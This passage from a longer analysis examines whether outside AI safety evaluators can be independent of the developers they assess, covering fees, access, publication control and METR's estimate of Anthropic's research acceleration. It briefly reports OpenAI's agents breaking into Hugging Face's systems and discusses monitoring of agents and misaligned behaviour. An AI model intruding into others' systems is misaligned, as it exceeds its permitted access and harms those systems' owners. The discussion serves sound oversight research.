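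Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials. Each paper compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers).

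For results about harms, which are closer to what an AI safety evaluation measures, the ratio was 1.37. But that estimate came from only four papers and its interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the review doesn't show whether sponsorship makes a difference there.

The reviewers also looked for standard methodological faults, such as poor randomisation and selective reporting of outcomes, and found no difference between the two groups. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98, from six papers). Cochrane's reviewers infer a bias that the standard checks of study quality can't explain. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), they list several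 places where it could enter, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions.

Much of this could happen without dishonesty. An evaluator who gets an alarming result will usually look for a bug in the test, but she may not look if the result is reassuring. Over many evaluations, she will therefore correct more of the errors that make the model look bad than of those that make it look good.

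Medical Xpress quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, as calling the evidence "definitive", but the review itself rates the evidence on whether products worked as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Sponsors also weren't assigned to products at random. A company may mainly pay for trials of drugs it already has good reason to believe in, which would produce favourable results without any bias.

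Later data show a similar pattern. Among the 409 industry-funded trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of those funded by industry alone and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials may attract more citations, which could inflate both percentages, so the gap between them is more informative than their size.

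The evidence from animal research is more mixed. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. One possible explanation is that a company at that stage is still deciding whether to pay for human trials, so it wants accurate results. If so, a developer's private tests during training may be more trustworthy than the ones it writes up for a launch. However, 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies concluded in favour of the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others, although chance could account for that gap.

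The size of the effect in medicine can't be applied to AI. Researchers had made the full protocol available for 359 of those 409 heavily cited trials, while AI evaluators still lack settled practices. AI developers therefore probably have more discretion than drug companies, and the bias could be larger. On the other hand, repeating a drug trial takes patients and often years, while someone who doubts a test of a public model may be able to rerun it in a few days. A drug company also nearly always wants its drug to work, while an AI developer may want a high score or a low one. The medical evidence does support the premise that a stake in the result can shift findings without leaving obvious faults in the method, but the shop owner can't use it to work out the real rate of false promises.

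Separating a developer's testers from the teams that build and sell the model is worthwhile because it eases the pressure on the testers, but the company remains in control. The data on heavily cited trials offer limited evidence on how much separation would reduce bias. Results favoured the sponsor in 92.7% of trials where only industry staff had analysed the data, compared with 87.4% of the rest, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. These figures are too weak to establish that the source of funding matters more than who does the analysis, but if it does, a separate team of analysts would leave much of the bias in place.

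### What outsiders can check

The argument would be much weaker if outsiders could look for themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that public information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic introduced its own measurements by saying that the world can't see what is going on inside AI labs.

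Outsiders can rerun a test of a released model if the developer has published its prompts and scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum reports that reruns often reveal subtle but important problems. The original testers may have made mistakes in following their procedure, the model may be surprisingly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, or the scoring may contain a bias nobody had noticed. Even an honest developer couldn't have disclosed these faults, because it didn't know about them. The forum warns that a rerun may need a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, which are often hard to get.

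Developers have a better reply on expertise and equipment. Their staff know how they trained the model, and few outsiders could run the largest tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model with public weights, it tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks. This meant retraining the model to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure for this. So OpenAI ran the experiments itself and had outside assessors review its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure after their comments and explained why it rejected some of their recommendations.

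The gpt-oss review suggests that others can also vouch for a test when the developer is best placed to run it. Reviewing a test is still a weaker check than rerunning it. Assessors who only read about a method can notice that it measures the wrong thing but, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they can't catch errors that only appear when someone runs the test.

Developers don't claim that internal testing is enough. OpenAI writes that outside assessors provide "additional protections against self-confirmation", and the Frontier Model Forum says that they complement internal safety work without replacing it. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive,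 has said AI labs should rely on independent evaluators. These statements are only mildly against the companies' interests, because outside testing also helps them sell their models as safe. OpenAI says it hopes outside testing will foster trust, and it offers to pay all of its outside assessors, which can compromise their independence.

Since nobody can confirm everything, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that outsiders usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Bias could more easily overturn a narrow pass than one with a wide margin. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The shop owner can apply the same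 test to the chatbot. If she could tolerate false promises in 10% of these conversations, the developer's 2% may be good enough, but if 3% would put her out of business, she needs somebody else to check it.

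## How an outside evaluator can fail to be independent

When an outside evaluator depends on a developer, the developer rarely has to ask for a kinder report, because the evaluator can see what she might lose by writing a harsh one. She may want another contract or hope to work for the developer one day, or her employer may have other business with it. The developer may also be able to end her access or cut text from her report.

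In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated these matters with embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the companies. The public terms are more specific than the general standards for independence and differ a good deal between evaluators.

### Payment

A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator can choose someone else next time. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, chosen from firms the state regulator had certified.

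Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants. They moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a system that differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
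- A separate technical team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a step known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied. So the false reports were largely due to the terms of the work, not just a few dishonest firms.

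Because the researchers introduced the main changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. This matters for AI because developers might adopt only the convenient changes. For example, paying evaluators a flat fee from a central pool without checking their work again could give a lazy evaluator a guaranteed income.

Back-checks would also be harder to do for a chatbot. A chimney's emissions on a given day have a true value that another team can try to measure, but whether "I'm sure we can sort something out" counts as a promise depends on a scoring rule. A second evaluator who applied the same rule to a sample of the same transcripts would catch a colleague who had not followed it, but not one who had chosen a lenient rule.

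AI companies still choose their own evaluators, which Reuters reports is one reason experts doubt the evaluators' independence. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. According to CNBC (2026), Anthropic justified this by the importance and urgency of the work, and said that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

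Accenture's yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so Anthropic's fees almost certainly fall far below the 10% or 15% that other professions treat as material. But they could be a much larger share of revenue at Faculty, the Accenture subsidiary that leads the work. Regulators who applied a threshold only to Accenture would miss Faculty's possible dependence on Anthropic.

METR avoids depending on developers' fees by refusing payment for its evaluations, although it discloses in *Featured Research* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has agreed to a similar arrangement for a six-week pilot inside OpenAI. It explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that neither the lab nor its staff will take money from OpenAI, which will cover computing costs and provide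 devices and workspace. Evaluators who charge no fee can't lose one, but they still need someone to pay their salaries, and the developer can still withdraw the free computing.

### Other business with the developer

An evaluator's employer may earn much more from the developer in other ways than it does from the evaluation fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to the paper, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. A rule that covered only audit fees would not have removed that temptation.

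Accenture also had other business with Anthropic before Faculty became Anthropic's evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they had announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore stands to lose if customers stop trusting Claude, even if Anthropic never objects to anything Faculty writes. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which ties them together for longer than any single evaluation.

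In September, a group of evaluators published an open letter setting out their minimum conditions, and more than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. One condition is that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture appears to fail that condition unless its joint group with Anthropic is too small to count as significant. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. That gives Faculty a commercial reason to be honest, but the same reason wasn't enough to keep Andersen honest.

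A ban on other business with the developer would be a stronger safeguard than disclosure, but it could rule out many large consulting firms, which probably already work with AI developers. These firms have staff and security procedures that small nonprofits lack, and disclosure would keep them available. Separating Faculty's evaluators from the staff who sell Claude-related services would fall between the two. It would reduce the pressure on individual evaluators but would not change Accenture's overall stake.

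A ban on current business would also not cover business that an evaluator hopes to get. In November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but the company may attract another offer of that size, and its owners would have reason to stay on good terms with the likely buyer.

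Goodfire's role also mixes evaluation with service. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug and improve models, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but a customer who reads that "four independent assessors" examined OpenAI's models could easily assume that all four had the same job.

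### Access that the developer can withdraw

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, thinks evaluators face the same pressure that Whittaker described among researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure. She told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says that METR's early evaluations for Anthropic and OpenAI relied on informal procedures, and that METR wanted, but did not yet have, formal arrangements and commitments on access.

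In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Reuters reports that the nonprofits stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

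This required no threat from OpenAI. The researchers' motive was also partly public-spirited, since a report that frightened developers could keep outsiders from seeing the next incident. Such a motive is hard to guard against because rules on fees and shareholdings target people who might profit from a mild report, but a conscientious evaluator with no money at stake can still soften one to protect future investigations.

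Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR investigation. He says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that nobody specified what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job, and he believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, says in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing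 its intellectual property.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They also said that the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had described in their open letter, and that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI did not publish the evidence because it generally keeps employment matters private.

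Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Employees may well have mishandled confidential material while doing valuable safety work, and a company may also use a real rule as a pretext. The effect on evaluators is much the same either way. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. An engineer who doesn't know why Korbak was dismissed will probably tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. Written rules on what employees may share would help in either case, by protecting both OpenAI's secrets and the people whose job is to talk to outsiders.

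The terms OpenAI announced on 16 November control assessors' conversations with employees more closely. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, another of the four assessors, can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships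 over time.

OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends, although Transluce says OpenAI may screen them only for issues such as security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises this power and OpenAI's influence over what the assessors investigate. METR will study misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions) in one large training run, where it can set its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A developer that sets the scope of an evaluation can therefore leave out an embarrassing subject without interfering in the evaluation itself.

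Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. These terms make refusals visible and perhaps embarrassing, but OpenAI still decides what access to grant.

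They also can't protect the next agreement. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but hadn't finalised the details in November. The pilot runs for six weeks from early December, so Transluce may be writing its report while it negotiates for more access. A contract that settled both stages at the outset would have reduced the pressure this creates. A permanent solution would require someone other than the developer to decide whether the evaluator can come back.

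### Control of publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people whom Reuters didn't name said that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control in their negotiations with evaluators. The companies feared that reports or departing evaluators could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on.

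Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

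Neither reply directly contradicts the sources, because Anthropic described its current position and OpenAI denied only one form of control. Reuters saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If such a contract defines confidential information broadly enough to cover nearly everything the evaluator learns inside the company, most of the report will need consent, and a right to redact can come close to a right to approve.

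A week later, Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received offices, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic, a French technology site, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand. If METR finds the redactions excessive, it can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

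METR is the only evaluator so far at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish on similar terms, while those at the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level. Reuters reports that Anthropic's partnerships other than METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic, may therefore also have less freedom to publish than METR.

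| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can examine | What limits publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve the review |
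| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, with selected internal evaluations and transcripts, for six weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

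Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would hardly affect the shop owner, whose chatbot runs on a released model. It matters more to anyone worried about what OpenAI's systems do before release, which is when the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted. The public won't see Transluce's complete findings, but the Safety and Security Committee will receive them, so somebody outside the company's management will see them.

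Under a rule that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo's announcement, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer told Apollo that a safety monitor had been switched off for a week. The rule could prevent Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding as a finding, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the testimony it might most want to keep private. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

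Developers have reasonable grounds for some redactions. After Anthropic cut parts of a METR report in November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would have shown others how to speed up theirs. The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company with commercial secrets. Readers who can't see the missing text can't tell how much each reason influenced the cuts.

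A reviewer who has seen the redacted material can help readers judge the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the unredacted version, and METR assessed the redactions against four criteria. This is a better safeguard than a bare notice that material is missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, so the safeguard is only as good as METR's independence in other respects.

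A contract on redactions also does little about subtler editing. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after OpenAI's feedback, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, although METR approved the final text. Much of this editing may have improved the reports, but moving an alarming result from the first page to the ninth would change what most readers learn from a report, even if no text was deleted. Publishing the developer's comments with the report, minus any trade secrets, would let readers see which changes the developer had requested.

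By November, the companies also had more at stake in the wording than their trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued OpenAI over what the state called a loss of control of its AI. An evaluator's report could affect a developer's share price or become evidence in court, and the developer's lawyers will read the draft with both possibilities in mind.

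### Staff who move between the two sides

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may not want to annoy it, and one who used to work there may trust old colleagues too readily. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, for example, had come from Arthur Andersen, so Andersen's auditors were checking a former colleague's work. The US Congress later barred accounting firms from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers had worked on that audit for the firm during the previous year.

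The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover disclosures of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". Such periods make an immediate job offer less tempting, but an evaluator can still hope for one in two years. They also don't address friendships, which may matter more than job offers in a small field.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the disclosure understates the problem. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if its staff had to meet the legal standard for accountants. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

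The last point still holds after the October agreement, since Anthropic entered into it voluntarily. The effect of social ties is harder to predict. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others object that METR comes from the AI safety movement, to which Anthropic has close links. People in that movement tend to worry about catastrophic risks, so shared assumptions could make METR too alarmed about some dangers as easily as too lenient towards Anthropic. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, for example over whether the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. This is evidence that METR does not simply defer to Anthropic, though the two organisations could still share blind spots.

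Koivula and Tlaie recommend that assessors who work with a single developer be rotated after a fixed period, as the UK requires for auditors of listed companies. A new team is less likely to have friends at the developer, but it will need months to learn how the developer's systems work. With so few qualified evaluators, developers might also end up exchanging the same teams.

Some measures that developers want for other reasons could make evaluators less independent. According to one of Reuters' sources, the companies discussed preventing evaluators who are embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also leave an evaluator with one company to work for instead of several. Another proposal was to have the developer's employees watch the embedded team, which could discourage engineers from speaking frankly. METR's arrangement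 with Anthropic avoids some of these problems by preventing METR's other researchers from seeing the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets without tying all of METR to one developer, but it also means that fewer colleagues can check the embedded team's reasoning.

### Who could pay instead

If developers shouldn't pay their evaluators directly, someone else has to, and philanthropy currently funds much of the work. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. This funding lets it refuse developers' money, which a small consultancy could rarely afford to do.

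Donors can have financial interests too. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and is a prominent donor to AI safety organisations. A donor with no investments may still have firm views about which dangers deserve attention. A donor who wants to prevent catastrophes will probably pay to test whether a model can help build a weapon, but not to test whether it promises refunds to furniture customers. Koivula and Tlaie also consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale now needed.

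They propose a common fund instead. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. This resembles the central pool in Gujarat and, unlike philanthropic funding, would prevent developers from choosing their own evaluators.

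However, the companies would still pay as a group and could share an interest in lenient evaluations. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum should bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, and a board with a majority from outside the industry would make it harder for the companies to set lenient rules together. Neither measure would help much unless the fund could also secure access, because a developer could still refuse to let in an assessor whom the fund chose and paid.

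A government can compel payment and access, so in principle it is the strongest candidate. But its own interests can bias it in either direction. It may want its country's developers to beat foreign rivals, or it may buy their models for its own agencies and not want to learn that it chose badly. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he doesn't intend to impede the industry. An evaluator that relied on such a government for its yearly budget might worry about politics as much as a private evaluator worries about clients.

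Public funding would differ from the licensing schemes that several American lawmakers support. The policy nonprofit Fathom has promoted independent verification organisations, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, includes them. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on big AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". This could still happen under licensing. Gujarat's auditors were already certified by the regulator when they reported that 7% of plants broke the particulate limit. If developers can choose and pay among licensed organisations, licensing may exclude incompetent evaluators without changing the incentives of the rest. A regulator could fix this by assigning the organisations itself and re-examining some of their work.

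Insurers have a more direct financial reason to want the truth, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer AI developers substantially lower premiums for credible outside evaluations, which would give developers a reason to pay for rigorous ones.

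But an insurer cares about the losses it would have to cover, which may differ from the harm the AI causes. If the law makes the shop liable for the chatbot's false promises, the developer's insurer has little reason to count them. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want liability laws that clearly assign responsibility for harm caused by advanced AI. They also note that AI risks could be global and hit many customers at once, which makes them much harder to insure than car accidents. An insurer might also keep its findings private because they would help competitors price the same risk, in which case the shop owner could learn something from the premium but would never see the test.

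## What outside evaluators have added, and how access limits them

An outside evaluator's contribution is hard to measure because insiders and outsiders rarely analyse the same confidential data and then publish separate conclusions. METR and Anthropic came close in 2026, when both tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters because if each new model helps the company build the next one sooner, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

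On 5 November, METR published two reports, a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report and an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the company's programme of embedded evaluators.

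### A threshold at twice the speed

Anthropic has set a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. The threshold marks when these precautions should be in place, and a model can cross it without being very dangerous. METR could therefore agree that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low while finding it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

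In the public version of its August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

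Anthropic's public wording wasn't false, since someone whose best guess is slightly under two, and who suspects that guess is too high, can fairly say "less than two". But a reader who saw only the public version would probably have assumed a comfortable margin below a threshold that was meant to trigger expensive precautions.

### How METR estimated the pace

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time and found that they had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees could start using it.

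The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or statistical method, much as the interval around METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol left out the choice of scoring rule. Brinsa reports that METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 by changing its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez says that almost every version of the analysis gave a value of around two. Both can be true if the extreme values are rare, but a reader who saw only one of these descriptions would misjudge how certain the result is.

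When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025 and has since been catching up, which would make its acceleration look bigger than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so its models' scores would understate its progress.

Toby Ord arrived at 1.4 in a different way. Rodriguez reports his argument that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If so, the faster rise in scores after October 2025 could be partly a single jump. This is consistent with METR's confident finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, since compute can grow in large steps and still have a steady average growth rate. Later models are the best test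 of Ord's argument, because after a one-off jump, scores should go back to rising at the old rate from a higher level. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026, and Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models led METR to consider a lasting change more plausible than a jump.

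METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and on internal data that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because the index consists of problems whose answers are easy to check, while research often consists of deciding which problem to work on.

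The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. Anthropic's researchers described trying many more ideas now that Claude can set up an experiment that used to take a day or two, but one of them said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began in late 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in that period, which weakens the timing as evidence that AI was responsible.

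METR gave little weight to the most dramatic productivity figure, which came from informal Slack polls where the company's staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People who feel this much faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish, and many of their extra experiments may lead nowhere.

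METR's two best guesses don't quite settle whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports the company's August claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, assuming the causes add up. That is below two, but the gap is well within the uncertainty. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, judging by the current pace and by what it expects of its next models. The company added only that it was evaluating the implications.

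### Independence or newer data?

Anthropic and METR published several estimates within three months, and they differ for more than one reason.

| Source of the estimate | Estimate | What it drew on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August report, public version | Less than 2 | Models up to mid-July |
| Anthropic's August report, private version | Just below 2, possibly above | The same models |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 | One of Anthropic's leading indicators |
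| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's own analysis |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 | The benchmark index |
| METR's assessment in November | 1.9 on the index, about 2 overall | The index with newer unreleased models, interviews and confidential records |

Newer data explain the step from 1.7 to 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the rate of progress never changed. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. An evaluator needed access to see this but did not need to be independent, since Anthropic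 already had the scores and could have done the same calculation.

Independence is a more plausible explanation for the disagreement about August. METR and Anthropic read the same private report but described a number very close to a threshold differently. Even so, Anthropic had already conceded in private that the number might have passed two, so METR contributed mainly by telling people outside the company. Hindsight may also have helped METR, since it judged the July models in November, after seeing how later models had turned out.

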